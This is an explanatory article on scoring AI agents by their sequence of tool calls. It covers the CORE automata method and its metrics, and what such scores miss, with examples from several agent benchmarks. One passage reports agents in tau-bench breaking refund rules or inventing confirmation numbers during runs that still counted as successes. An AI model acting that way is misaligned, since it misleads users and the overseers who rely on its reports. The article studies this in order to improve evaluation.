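# What action sequences miss when AI agents are evaluated: timing, continuous control, user-perceived quality and randomness

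## What does it mean to score an agent by its sequence of actions?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model together with a set of functions it can call, such as ones that look up a bank balance, send a message or open a valve on a farm robot. The agent receives a request in plain language, chooses a function and its arguments, reads the result, and keeps making calls this way until it stops. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and its trace is the full record of that attempt, with whatever arguments, times, observations and messages the software logged. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead calls the attempt a "trial" and the record a "transcript", with "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for "transcript".

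Most evaluations of such agents score the end of a rollout, either by checking the final answer or by comparing the final state of a database or simulated world with the state the task called for. Others score the steps taken to get there. They commonly reduce the trace to an ordered list of discrete labels, usually one per tool call, and measure how far this list is from one that counts as correct. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025) formalized this idea in *CORE* using finite automata. They also noted that such a list may not capture timing inside a call, continuous control, or the quality of a human user's experience.

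### Why the route matters

Final-state scoring takes little work, and it gives equal credit to every sequence of actions that reaches the correct final state. This is often desirable because many requests have several valid solutions, as *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) points out. But it also gives full credit when the sequence itself is unacceptable. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent asked to check whether a company's terms of service include a rule against fraud and, if so, to enforce it. The agent enforces the rule without checking, but the final state is still correct because the rule happens to be in the terms. In another of their examples, an agent transfers money wrongly and then reverses the transfer. The final balances are correct, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong place. They also mention a moisture sensor that reports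 only whether a plant has had water, so an agent can briefly over-irrigate without changing the final reading.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents behave badly on the way to a successful result in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on every task, then had a language model search each run that the benchmark counted as a success for six kinds of violation, such as breaking a refund rule or inventing a confirmation number. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral led Kimi by 0.68 to 0.61 before these runs were excluded and trailed it by 0.16 to 0.27 afterwards. The researchers read all 131 airline runs with violations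 and agreed with the automatic judge on roughly 94% of them.

A score computed from tool calls alone would catch fewer of these cases than a reader might expect from the headline figure. On the airline tasks, only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke a policy. Most of the others were in what the agent told the customer, which a list of tool calls doesn't record. According to Cao and colleagues, a log of calls is enough to check that the right tools ran in the right order with the right parameters, but checking that the agent reported its data correctly also requires the observations, the rules and the messages.

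### Symbols, alphabets and automata

To compare routes mechanically, an evaluator needs a notation for them. A symbol is a discrete label for one step of a rollout, and the alphabet is the finite set of symbols that the evaluation uses. The encoding is the rule that reduces a rollout to an ordered list of symbols, called the action sequence. In CORE, a symbol consists of a function name and its arguments, so watering plant A and watering plant B have different symbols.

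An argument such as an amount of water can take infinitely many values, but an alphabet must be finite. Michelakis and colleagues therefore list the combinations of function and arguments relevant to each prompt, and match every raw call against that list. In a world with three plants, the watering function yields three valid symbols, and a call that names a fourth plant is invalid.

A finite automaton is a set of states with transition rules, each giving the state that a symbol leads to from a given state. One state is the start, and one or more states count as proper ends. The automaton is deterministic if a given symbol never leads from one state to two different ones. In the paper's notation, the automaton for a task is (Q, A, α, q₀, F), where Q is the set of states, A the alphabet, α the transition function, q₀ the start state and F the set of end states. When we follow a rollout through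 the automaton, each symbol either leads to a next state or has no transition from the current one.

The paper's running example is a farm rover that must bring a prescribed amount of water to one plant. At the start the safety lock is on and the rover stands away from the plant. The correct sequence has six symbols:

unlock_safety → move → scan → open_valve → water → log

An automaton that accepts this sequence and no other order needs seven states: locked, unlocked, at the plant, scanned, valve open, watered and logged. The state "scanned" has no arrow for "water" because the valve is still shut.

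### From a rollout to a score

CORE runs each action sequence through the automaton in order and classifies each step by its effect on the state. A progress step changes the state, while a self-loop, such as a repeated sensor reading or a write that alters nothing, leaves it unchanged. If the transition for a step is undefined, CORE records the step as harmful and keeps the automaton in its current state, so that a later correct call can still make progress.

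In this scheme, "harmful" is a technical label for any action that the automaton's author did not provide for in the current state, from opening the wrong valve to sending a harmless message twice. The label depends on the state, so the same bank transfer is a progress step after authorisation but harmful before it.

Condensation then deletes the self-loops and keeps the progress steps and the harmful ones, so an agent that reads a sensor five times loses nothing at this stage. But condensation would also delete a mandatory check that only reads, because reading doesn't change the world. For the evaluation to penalize a skipped scan, the automaton must have a separate state that only a scan can reach. The rover's reference path includes "scan" as a step, so its automaton must have such a state.

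A reference path is an action sequence that counts as correct for the task. CORE calls a reference path "golden" if it has no harmful steps or self-loops, and a task can have several such paths. The paths come from automata that people have to write and check, and this work grows with the task.

**Path-Correctness** compares the condensed sequence with the nearest reference path. It rests on the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For a condensed sequence x, a reference path r and an edit distance d between them, the score is

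PC(x, r) = 1 − 2d / (|x| + |r| + d)

where |x| and |r| are the lengths. If a task has several reference paths, the highest value counts. Suppose that the rover omits the scan. Its sequence has five symbols, the reference path has six, and one insertion repairs the difference, so Path-Correctness is 1 − 2/12 = 0.833.

The score is 1 only for a perfect match and 0 only if one of the two sequences is empty. Six calls that have nothing in common with the rover's six need six substitutions, yet they still score 1 − 12/18 = 0.333. An average of 0.4 is therefore only slightly better than the score for two sequences of equal length with no calls in common.

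The **harmful-call rate** is the number of harmful steps divided by N, the length of the condensed sequence. **Prefix criticality** also takes their position into account:

PrefixCrit = 1 − [(1 − β) / (1 − βᴺ)] · Σ mₖβᵏ

The sum runs over the positions k = 0 to N − 1, and mₖ is 1 if the step at position k is harmful and 0 otherwise. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller β gives early mistakes more weight. Despite the name, higher values are better, and a sequence without harmful steps scores 1.

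**Efficiency** is the only one of these measures that CORE computes before condensation, so every call counts, including idle reads. It equals ℓ*/n, where n is the number of calls in the rollout and ℓ* is the length of the longest reference path that is no longer than the rollout. It is undefined if the rollout is shorter than every reference path.

The table gives the formulas' results for seven possible rollouts of the rover, with β = 0.5. They are for an automaton that allows only the order given above, plus repeated scans as self-loops.

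| Rollout | Edit distance | Path-Correctness | Harmful-call rate | Prefix criticality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scans three times in a row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Omits scan | 1 | 0.833 | 0.6 | 0.774 | undefined |
| Waters with the wrong dose | 1 | 0.846 | 0.333 | 0.952 | 1 |
| Calls water before open_valve | 2 | 0.714 | 0.333 | 0.921 | 1 |
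| Extra open_valve at the very start | 1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.496 | 0.857 |
| Extra open_valve at the very end | 1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.992 | 0.857 |

Only prefix criticality distinguishes the last two rows. It also responds more strongly than the other measures to a valve command given while the safety lock is still on. A side effect of the design is that one mistake, such as the omitted scan, can make several calls count as harmful. Without the scan, the automaton stays in the state "at the plant", which has no arrow for any of the three calls that follow, so three of the five calls count as harmful. A reader who took the harmful-call rate for a count of separate mistakes would judge this rover four times as dangerous as the one that tried to open a valve under lock.

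The wrong dose counts as one substitution, however large the error. Half a litre too much and fifty litres too much both score 0.846, because the comparison checks only whether the symbols match. Efficiency stays at 1 because the number of calls was right.

CORE's fifth measure averages Path-Correctness with a score for order. The order score is Kendall's τ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which compares how many pairs of items are in the same order in two lists with how many are in the opposite order. For the rover that waters before it opens the valve, 14 of 15 pairs are in the right order, so the order score is 0.933 and the average is 0.824. This is higher than the 0.714 from Path-Correctness alone, which counts a swap of neighbouring actions as two edits.

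At least one worked example in the paper by Michelakis and colleagues doesn't match the paper's formulas. In it, an agent should send an urgent message once but sends it three times. The paper counts the two extra sends as harmful, and its values for efficiency (1/3) and prefix criticality (0.571) match the formulas. But it gives Path-Correctness as 0.50, when an edit distance of 2 and sequence lengths of 3 and 1 give 1 − 4/6 = 0.333.

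The difference probably comes from a variant called harm-local refinement, which adds reference paths made by taking the agent's own sequence and either deleting each harmful step or replacing it with a legal read. One such path would be a send followed by two reads. Its length is 3 and its edit distance from the triple send is 2, so the score would be 1 − 4/8, or exactly 0.50. The variant is meant to avoid accumulating penalties for a local mistake. An appendix includes these extra references in the definition of Path-Correctness, but the main text reports the two versions as separate scores, so anyone comparing published values needs to know which version was used.

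The scores printed for the unchecked fraud rule example also don't follow from the paper's rules. The agent made one call where the reference path has two, so the formula leaves efficiency undefined, but the paper prints 0.0. The paper sets the order score to 0.5 when fewer than two symbols match, so the composite with the order score should be 0.50, but the paper prints 0.25.

### What the experiment found

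Michelakis and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds that included a farm, a robot arm, a bank, a file system and a legal department. The paper gives the number of worlds as 14 in its text and 15 in its tables. Each world had about ten tasks, each with a start state and a human-verified automaton. The agents were eight small language models: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and six open Qwen models with half a billion to eight billion parameters. The researchers left larger models for later work.

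The points of comparison were two checks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark for tool calls. One tests whether the final state is right, and the other tests whether the rollout contains the minimal set of calls needed for the request.

| World | Final state right | Needed calls present | Path-Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 75.1% | 82.2% | 0.826 |
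| File management | 83.3% | 76.0% | 0.711 |
| Validation | 100% | 76.7% | 0.705 |
| Web browsing | 100% | 57.6% | 0.452 |
| Robot arm | 22.9% | 2.1% | 0.449 |
| Farm | 20.0% | 22.0% | 0.425 |
| Legal compliance | 100% | 43.6% | 0.408 |

Legal compliance is the clearest case. The agents never failed when judged by the final state, but their average Path-Correctness was 0.41, the lowest of any world and not far above the one third that a sequence of the right length scores even if every call is wrong. They made 3.1 harmful calls per rollout, and the paper attributes the low score to skipped preconditions. The simple check for needed calls had already fallen to 43.6% in this world, so much of the problem was visible without automata or edit distances. CORE adds a grade for how far each rollout strayed and a record of where. The two kinds of scoring hardly disagree in the farm and arm worlds,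 where one might expect the route to matter most, because the agents mostly failed by both.

Two of the models, o4-mini and Qwen3-8B, reached the right final state about equally often, in 79.8% and 80.5% of cases. Scoring only the final state would miss that o4-mini did better on Path-Correctness (0.812 to 0.744) and efficiency (0.748 to 0.591).

The smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, scored 0.508 on Path-Correctness, above the 0.460 of the seven-billion-parameter version, although it reached the right final state in only 49.3% of cases against 68.3%. It usually stopped after about two calls, while the larger model averaged twelve, four of them harmful. On short tasks, an agent that does little can stay closer to the reference path than one that completes the task with harmful calls along the way. Michelakis and colleagues recommend reporting all the scores side by side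 instead of merging them into one number, and these results support that advice.

### Other ways to compare sequences

Edit distance is one of several ways to compare action sequences, and the choice of method affects the result. The strictest method is exact match, which requires the two sequences to be identical. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used it on travel-planning tasks where the reference is the cheapest path. Qwen3-8B completed 82.94% of the tasks but matched that path in 17.32%. In most of the mismatches, it reached the right answer by a more expensive path. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies exact match only to the names of the tools and checks the arguments separately, so a rover that used the right tools but the wrong dose would pass the first test and fail the second.

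The longest common subsequence is the longest list of symbols that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) divides the length of this subsequence by the length of the longer sequence. The rover that omits the scan and the rover that waters too early both score 5/6 (0.833) on this measure, whereas Path-Correctness ranks the second below the first.

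*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) replaces the reference path with a list of weighted rules, such as "every search must precede the answer", and scores a trace by the weighted share of rules it satisfies. It still uses an edit distance as part of a training reward, but counts the right tool with wrong arguments as half an edit, whereas CORE counts it as a full edit.

Two measures from late 2026 try to do without hand-written reference paths. *DetourBench* (2026) restricts its tasks so that a computer can search every possible route and find the smallest number of actions that leads to success. The paper criticizes CORE's efficiency measure because its reference point shifts with the length of the rollout and vanishes for short ones. A fixed minimum avoids both problems but requires tasks simple enough to search completely. The results also suggest that stronger models still differ in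 the routes they take. All five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, solved eight of the 25 tasks in all three repeats, but their scores on those tasks for closeness to the minimum still differed by 0.07 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the environment could carry out each call at the point where the agent makes it, and records how far a rollout gets before the first call that fails this test. In the most extreme setting, where a Llama 4 Maverick agent followed an unchecked plan, 138 of 148 successful rollouts (93.2%) contained an invalid call that the agent later recovered from. The test accepts any workable order of calls. An executable call can still be a bad idea, and the paper states that its measure does not certify safety or correctness.

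### The limits that the authors of CORE state

In an appendix, Michelakis and colleagues claim that their five measures together suffice to detect and quantify every failure that can arise from an agent's sequence of calls. They make the claim informally and restrict it to failures that the automaton can express. If two rollouts yield the same action sequence, any score that depends only on that sequence will be the same for both. The claim also assumes, among other things, that a rollout's cost and delay are roughly proportional to its number of calls. This assumption leaves out timing, so a call to "water" counts as one step whether it takes four seconds or four minutes.

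The paper says its symbols may not capture fine-grained timing within a call, continuous control, or "human-facing UX quality", meaning the experience of the people who use the system. For example, the rover's sequence contains "water" as a single symbol, with the plant and the dose as arguments. It doesn't record how evenly the water flowed, whether the arm shook, or whether the farmer could understand the log. To cover such effects, the paper proposes extending the alphabet or adding task-specific measures, but it doesn't work out either proposal. It also predicts that the reliance on automata will become a bottleneck in more varied environments, and reports that the method is being installed on a real smart farm.

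Their last reservation is about randomness. If an automaton leads from each state to exactly one next state, the same call always has the same effect. On a real farm, a wheel can slip or a sensor can drop out, so the same agent with the same instructions may produce a clean sequence on one run and a poor one on another. Michelakis and colleagues suggest that stochastic environments may call for distributional versions of the scores, such as means or quantiles over many rollouts.

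## When can a good rollout and a bad one produce the same sequence?

A good rollout and a bad one produce the same action sequence whenever they differ only in things that the encoding leaves out. No score that depends only on the sequence can then tell them apart. The argument has three premises:

1. An encoding gives every rollout exactly one action sequence, but many rollouts share a sequence. A finite alphabet makes this unavoidable, because durations, forces and wordings can vary without limit while the number of sequences of a given length is finite.
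2. A score that depends only on the sequence has the same value for all rollouts that share it. If E is the encoding and f the formula, the score of a rollout r is f(E(r)). So if E(r₁) = E(r₂), the two scores are equal.
3. In some tasks, an acceptable rollout and an unacceptable one share a sequence.

So in those tasks no formula f can separate the good rollout from the bad one. Moving the pass mark doesn't help, since any mark passes both or fails both. Replacing the edit distance with a neural network doesn't help either if the network's only input is the sequence.

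The first two premises follow from the definitions of an encoding and a score, so any dispute is about the third, which depends on the task and the alphabet. In a bank transfer, the order of calls may be enough to tell a good rollout from a bad one if all that matters is that authorisation comes before payment, but not if the speed of the payment matters too.

The size of the problem depends on the mix of acceptable and unacceptable rollouts that produce the same sequence. If 10% of the rollouts with a certain sequence are unacceptable, the best verdict is "pass", which is wrong 10% of the time. In general, if a share p is unacceptable, the lowest possible error rate for that sequence is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Collecting more rollouts improves the estimate of p but doesn't reduce this error.

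*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result for single symbols. Suppose an evaluator merges some symbols of the original alphabet into groups. Let Y be the outcome of a rollout, A an original symbol, and C the symbol that replaces it. Then H(Y | C) ≥ H(Y | A), where H is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the symbol is known. Merging symbols can't add information about the outcome, and it loses none only if the symbols merged together all occur with the same mix of outcomes.

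### Three rovers with perfect scores

The farm rover shows how easily the third premise can hold. Imagine three rollouts that make the six calls of the reference path in the right order, with the right plant and dose:

- The slow rover delivers the dose at a trickle over forty minutes, and the other plants on its round stand dry through the midday heat.
- The rough rover jolts its arm while watering and cracks the plant's stem.
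- The careless rover waters well but writes only "done" in the log, so the farmer can't tell which plant had water or how much.

All three score 1 on Path-Correctness, prefix criticality, order and efficiency, and have a harmful-call rate of 0, as does a rover that does everything well. The automaton adds no information, because its state depends only on the calls. When the agent calls open_valve, the automaton moves to "valve open" even if the valve jams.

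The careless rover's score depends on how the evaluator defines the alphabet. Because the log text is an argument, the evaluator could give each text its own symbol, but then a clear entry worded slightly differently from the reference would count as a wrong call. To avoid this, the evaluator has to use one symbol for many texts, possibly including "done".

### Where the information goes missing

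A good rollout and a bad one can produce the same sequence when they differ only inside a step. A call lasts for some time, but its symbol is a single point in the sequence. The slow flow and the jolt both happen between the start of "water" and its return. The sequence also omits a call's result if the symbol records only the call's name and arguments. In SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, Cho and colleagues found an error rate of 0.31 at the file-editing step in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones. Their encoding uses the same symbol for an edit that returns an error and one that works.

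A good rollout and a bad one can make the same calls in the same order but differ in what happens between calls. The rover might wait for an hour with its safety lock off before it moves. Someone might step into the row after the scan and before the valve opens, making the scan out of date. A list of tool calls also omits what the agent tells a user between calls, which is where Cao and colleagues found most of their airline violations.

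Some effects of a rollout are never recorded in the trace. For example, the trace includes the word "done" but not the farmer's confusion a day later. A richer encoding can't recover such effects, because the trace is itself a lossy record of what happened and the argument above applies to it too. To detect them, the evaluator needs another sensor or has to ask the farmer.

In the example from Michelakis and colleagues, a moisture sensor misses over-irrigation. Scoring the whole action sequence reveals the problem if the excess water comes from an extra call or a wrong dose, since both change the sequence. But if the valve sticks open for a few seconds during a correct call, the sequence is still correct and the sensor still reads "watered".

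### When a better score is enough

Comparing the action sequences of the good and the bad rollout can help show whether the encoding caused a misleading score. If the sequences are identical, only additional information can distinguish the rollouts. If they differ, the fault may lie in the reference paths or the formula, and the evaluator can fix it without logging more data.

Incomplete reference paths are one such fault. Suppose the rover can safely drive with its lock on, so "move" may come before "unlock_safety". If the automaton omits this order, a flawless rollout that follows it needs two edits and gets a Path-Correctness of 0.714. Adding the missing path raises the score to 1.

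CORE's results show how much the choice of references can affect scores for the same agent behaviour. Harm-local refinement raised average Path-Correctness from 0.573 to 0.814 in the desktop-management world, but only from 0.425 to 0.426 in the farm world. The higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because references built from the agent's own steps also make the comparison more lenient.

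A formula can also discard information that the sequence contains, as CORE's condensation does with repeated reads. Discarding repeats may be too lenient if every scan drains the battery or every read opens a customer's private record. The raw sequence still contains those calls, so another formula can penalise them.

Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, found a less obvious case in Earth-Agent, a benchmark for agents that analyse Earth-observation data. Its "Tool-Exact-Match" score is the number of calls that match the reference before the first mismatch, divided by the length of the reference. An agent that completes the reference and then makes unnecessary calls still gets a perfect score. On this measure, a rover that reopens the valve after its log entry would score 6/6.

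The researchers divided by the length of the longer sequence instead, which gives that rover a score of 6/7, or 0.857. They then rescored 1,532 existing results from 26 model configurations. The original formula had given a perfect score to 218 results (14.2%) that didn't match the reference exactly. The correction reversed nine pairwise rankings and moved GPT-4o into first place ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither formula measures whether the extra calls did any harm.

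### Equally good alignments that locate the error differently

An evaluator often wants to know where two sequences differ as well as by how much. An edit distance comes from an alignment, which pairs the steps of the two sequences and marks the insertions, deletions and substitutions. Several alignments may have the same smallest number of edits. Suppose one coding agent runs the same shell command forty times in a row and another runs it thirty-nine times. The distance is 1, but the missing command could be any of the forty.

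Zhang and colleagues measured how often such ties change a conclusion. They used public trajectories from Raj and colleagues, who had compared an agent's behaviour on a task with and without a change to the input, such as shuffled column headers. Each symbol in a sequence was only the name of a tool. Of 1,699 pairs of sequences, 1,586 had an edit distance above zero. Zhang and colleagues averaged the positions of the edits in each pair and classed the average as early if it fell in the first 40% of the run and late if it fell in the second half.

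Two fixed tie-breaking rules, one favouring the left and the other the right, gave different labels for 55.9% of the 1,586 pairs, although both always returned an alignment with the minimum number of edits. For 47.5% of the pairs, the average position across all optimal alignments ranged from the early region into the late one, even when two ways of measuring position were required to agree.

The ambiguity was much greater for agents that repeat the same action. The range averaged 0.466 of the run for an agent built on Codex and 0.094 for one built on OpenHands, whose actions were more varied. Raj and colleagues had described the changes as early or late for three combinations of agent, task set and altered input. Choosing another optimal alignment could reverse both descriptions for Codex, but not the one for OpenHands.

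Repeated calls can also make an order score unreliable. M3-Bench, another tool-use benchmark, pairs the calls of two trajectories by similarity and then checks whether the pairs are in the same order. When Zhang and colleagues compared one of its trajectories with itself, they found 32 equally good pairings, and the order score ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which was used.

These ties don't affect Path-Correctness, which uses only the number of edits, or prefix criticality, because CORE finds harmful steps by running the automaton rather than by aligning sequences. They matter when someone reads a single alignment as evidence of where an agent went wrong. For averages such as the position of the edits, an evaluator can report the full range with little extra work. As another precaution, the diagnostic for coding agents in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) repeats the comparison with a second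 alignment method and with a different reference run.

The encoding is partly responsible, because it records tool names without arguments, which makes distinct calls look alike. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every tool name with the same symbol, the share of ambiguous pairs rose from 48.8% to 93.0%. Adding arguments would distinguish many of the pairs, but not those in M3-Bench, where the repeated calls also have identical arguments.

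### How much do the symbols reveal about failure?

The experiments by Cho and colleagues help separate the limits of an encoding from those of a score. They used twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse websites, operate computers or serve customers. They turned each message into a symbol by a fixed rule, using, for example, the name of the tool it called or, for plain text, the sender's role. The resulting alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols.

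A web article about the project, also called *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), describes a coding-agent trace with 47 messages and thousands of tokens that becomes a sequence of 11 symbols. The example isn't in the paper and is probably a simplified illustration, since it doesn't quite fit the stated rule, which would produce one symbol per message. Even with one symbol per message, the encoding drops file contents, the text of edits and the wording of errors.

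The researchers then built an automaton from the sequences in each dataset. It has a start state and one state for each symbol, so its current state depends only on the last symbol. It allows a transition from one symbol to another if the second followed the first in the data, though a filter removes most transitions that occurred only once. A sequence may end in any state. The paper measures acceptance by "replay fitness", the share of a sequence's symbols that the automaton can process.

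The paper uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether fitness can identify failed rollouts. AUROC is the probability that a score marks a randomly chosen failed rollout as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. A score that ranks every pair correctly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Rollouts with identical sequences always tie on a score computed only from the sequence, so if a share t of the pairs of failed and successful rollouts have identical sequences, the AUROC can't exceed 1 − t/2.

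Replay fitness had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, mainly because nearly every rollout, successful or not, had a fitness close to 1. Nearly every comparison was therefore a tie. The researchers had built the automaton from failures as well as successes, so it accepted patterns common in failures as readily as any others. CORE instead uses automata that people write to describe correct behaviour, and the chance result doesn't mean that automata of that kind would do equally badly.

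Learning from successes alone would have solved only part of the problem. On data from SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, an automaton built from the successes used 9 of the 25 states, while one built from the failures used all 25. But the 16 extra states came from rare variants in how the software parsed tool output. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the automata built from successes and failures had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents took each transition, which a yes-or-no acceptance test doesn't measure.

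Cho and colleagues got much better predictions by training a classifier on features of each state, such as how often a rollout visited it, how long its messages were and how many of them reported errors. Other features measured how improbable the rollout's transitions were. On held-out rollouts, the classifier's AUROC was 0.941 for the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, 0.799 for SWE-agent and 0.703 for SWE-smith, the lowest of the nine datasets.

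The paper's other comparisons suggest that the improvement doesn't come entirely from message lengths and error rates, which the symbols leave out. The researchers trained the same type of small neural network once on features of the symbol sequence alone, such as how many times each symbol occurred, and once on the features of each state. The table gives the average AUROC from repeated cross-validation, in which each network makes predictions for rollouts left out of its training.

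| Dataset | Symbol sequence only | Features of each state |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| AgentNet, desktop use | 0.878 | 0.920 |
| WebArena, websites | 0.848 | 0.861 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| SWE-agent, coding | 0.782 | 0.790 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| SWE-smith, coding | 0.663 | 0.699 |

Most of the gain over 0.50 therefore came from using the same symbols better. The features of each state added 0.007 to 0.053, and part of that may come from arranging the symbols' information more usefully. In the telecom tasks, the symbols were almost enough by themselves. In SWE-smith, neither set of features scored far above 0.50.

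A feature can also predict failure without making a rollout bad. Long edit messages were associated with failure on SWE-agent, but an evaluator who lowered scores for message length would penalise good rollouts that needed long edits.

The most direct evidence for the third premise is a count of the sequences that occurred in both successful and failed rollouts. There were 41 among the 1,730 distinct sequences on SWE-agent and 11 among the 442 on SWE-smith. No two of the 123 failures on SWE-smith had the same sequence, so 11 of them (9%) had exactly the same sequence as a successful rollout.

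These counts probably understate the problem. SWE-agent's traces averaged 87 steps, and two long sequences rarely match at every step, even if none of their differences affects the outcome. A sequence that occurs only once has one recorded outcome, but another rollout with the same sequence could end differently. Both coding datasets use the same symbol for a correct edit and a faulty one.

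## Which timing failures does the order of calls hide?

An action sequence records the order of the calls but not their timing, and the timing can go wrong in five ways:

- An action comes too late. The rover gives the right plant the right dose, two days after the plant died.
- An action comes too early. A fertilizer needs ten minutes to soak in before watering, and the rover waits for two.
- A call lasts too long, as with the slow rover that spends forty minutes on one plant.
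- A decision rests on information that has since changed. The agent reads that the water tank is full, and another rover empties it before the valve opens.
- Overlapping calls take effect in the wrong order. The agent tells a pump to fill the tank, gets the reply "started", and calls "water" while the tank is still empty.

Path-Correctness can be 1 in all five cases. Most experiments so far concern late actions and outdated information, because a language model that thinks for several seconds before each call can easily cause both.

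### A correct click that misses

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer screen, using three versions of the same small tasks. In the Paused version, the screen stood still while the model worked. In Replay, the agent saw the screen change, but an action that was correct at the start still counted. In Live, an action counted only if it was correct when it arrived.

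An agent running the model Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.3 seconds to click on a notification that vanished after 4 seconds. It succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live one. In another task, the agent had to click on a balloon that drifted across the screen at 8 pixels per second. Its success rate was 100% in Paused and Replay but 0% in Live. It met the deadline in Live but clicked where the balloon had been. The task takes one click, and a click that hits the balloon on a frozen screen can miss it on a moving one, so an acceptable rollout and an unacceptable one have the same action sequence.

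The researchers then kept every response time the same and changed only the screenshot used for the coordinates. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, while those based on the latest one always hit. The misses were therefore caused by outdated information rather than slowness itself. Running the model again on a newer screenshot often didn't help. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click hit in all 100 trials, but a second run of the model took so long that every click missed.

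Response time alone doesn't identify the fault either. Chen and Wang describe two runs in which the agent's click arrived 400 milliseconds after its last observation and missed a notification. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed to the click, so only faster delivery could have helped. In the other, it vanished before the agent committed, and a fresher screenshot could have prevented the mistake. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs the times of the observation, the change, the decision and the action's arrival.

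### Calls that return before they finish

Acting too early is a risk whenever a call returns before its effect is complete. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, studied this with simulated commands for Kubernetes, a system that runs software on a cluster of computers. The commands took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average to complete, with random variation. After issuing one, the agent had to decide how long to sleep before checking whether the command had finished. Its penalty was

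N · exp((T_confirm − T_done) / T_done)

where N is the number of checks, T_done the time the command really took, and T_confirm the time at which the agent learned that it was done. The best possible value is 1, for a single check at exactly the right moment. One check after 60 seconds costs 2.04 if the command took 35 seconds and 1.10 if it took 55.

GPT-5.1 chose good waiting times from the start. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited too long at first, then shortened their waits over twelve episodes, using a summary of the previous episode each time. The prompt had advised them to start cautiously and shorten the wait, so the improvement came partly from the prompt. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which happened to be enough for all three commands.

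If the symbol for "sleep" leaves out the duration, these strategies look alike whenever they need the same number of checks. Including the duration helps only partly, because the right wait varies from run to run and no fixed number in a reference path can be correct for every run.

Commands like these can also overlap. Suppose an agent starts the 55-second command, which enlarges the cluster, and five seconds later starts the 35-second one, which updates a program. If both take their average time, the update finishes 15 seconds before the enlargement. If the new program needs the larger cluster, the update finishes too early, even though the agent made the calls in the right order.

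### Why a simulator that waits can't show the cost of thinking

Many benchmarks pause the simulated world while the model generates its next call. *ARE* (2025), which describes a simulation platform from Meta, names τ-bench and the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench as examples. Pausing removes the risk that the world will change before the agent acts, so a model that thinks for a second and one that thinks for an hour get the same result if they choose the same actions. Timestamps in the trace would show how long each model thought, but not how the delay would have affected the outcome in a world that kept running.

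Pausing is still useful for measuring the quality of decisions separately from their speed. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, the bomb's clock runs by default while the models generate text, so every word uses up game time. In the other mode, the game pauses while they generate text, and they have a limited number of steps. The difference between a model's two results measures how much its thinking time worsens its performance.

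### How Gaia2 checks timing

Gaia2, which runs on Meta's platform, combines a running clock with a check on individual actions. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 human-written scenarios for a simulated smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools, and 160 of them are mainly about time. In one, the user tells the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day to ask who will order the cab, and to order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

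Simulated time passes while the model generates text. Messages, cancellations and other events arrive at scheduled times, or at a set interval after another event, whatever the agent is doing. Time stops only between turns, after the agent has reported to the user and before the next instruction arrives. An agent with nothing to do can call a wait function, which makes the simulation jump from event to event so that long waits take little real time. The software pauses the simulation during each request to the model, then moves the clock forward by the generation time, so that server outages and rate limits don't distort the results.

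The reference for each scenario is a dependency graph of the required write actions, meaning those that change something, such as sending a message. An arrow from one action to another means that the first must come earlier. Agents may read as much as they like without penalty. The verifier, the program that decides whether a rollout succeeded, works in four steps:

1. It counts how often the agent used each writing tool. The counts must equal those in the reference.
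2. It takes the reference actions in an order that respects the arrows and looks for a matching action by the agent. Arguments such as an email's ID must be identical, while a language model judges free text.
3. It checks that the agent had already carried out everything on which the matched action depends.
4. If the reference sets a delay of more than one second after an earlier action or event, the agent's action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the prescribed moment.

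The rollout fails if any reference action has no match. Suppose the reference puts the cab order 180 seconds after the messages. The verifier accepts an order between 175 and 205 seconds. An agent that orders after 20 seconds and one that orders after ten minutes both fail, although they perform the same sequence of write actions as an agent that orders on time. Annotators enter "immediately" as a delay of 2 seconds, which gives the agent up to 27 seconds.

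Unlike a single reference path, a graph also allows two actions in either order if both depend only on a third. The time windows limit how early or late an action can come, but not how long a call lasts.

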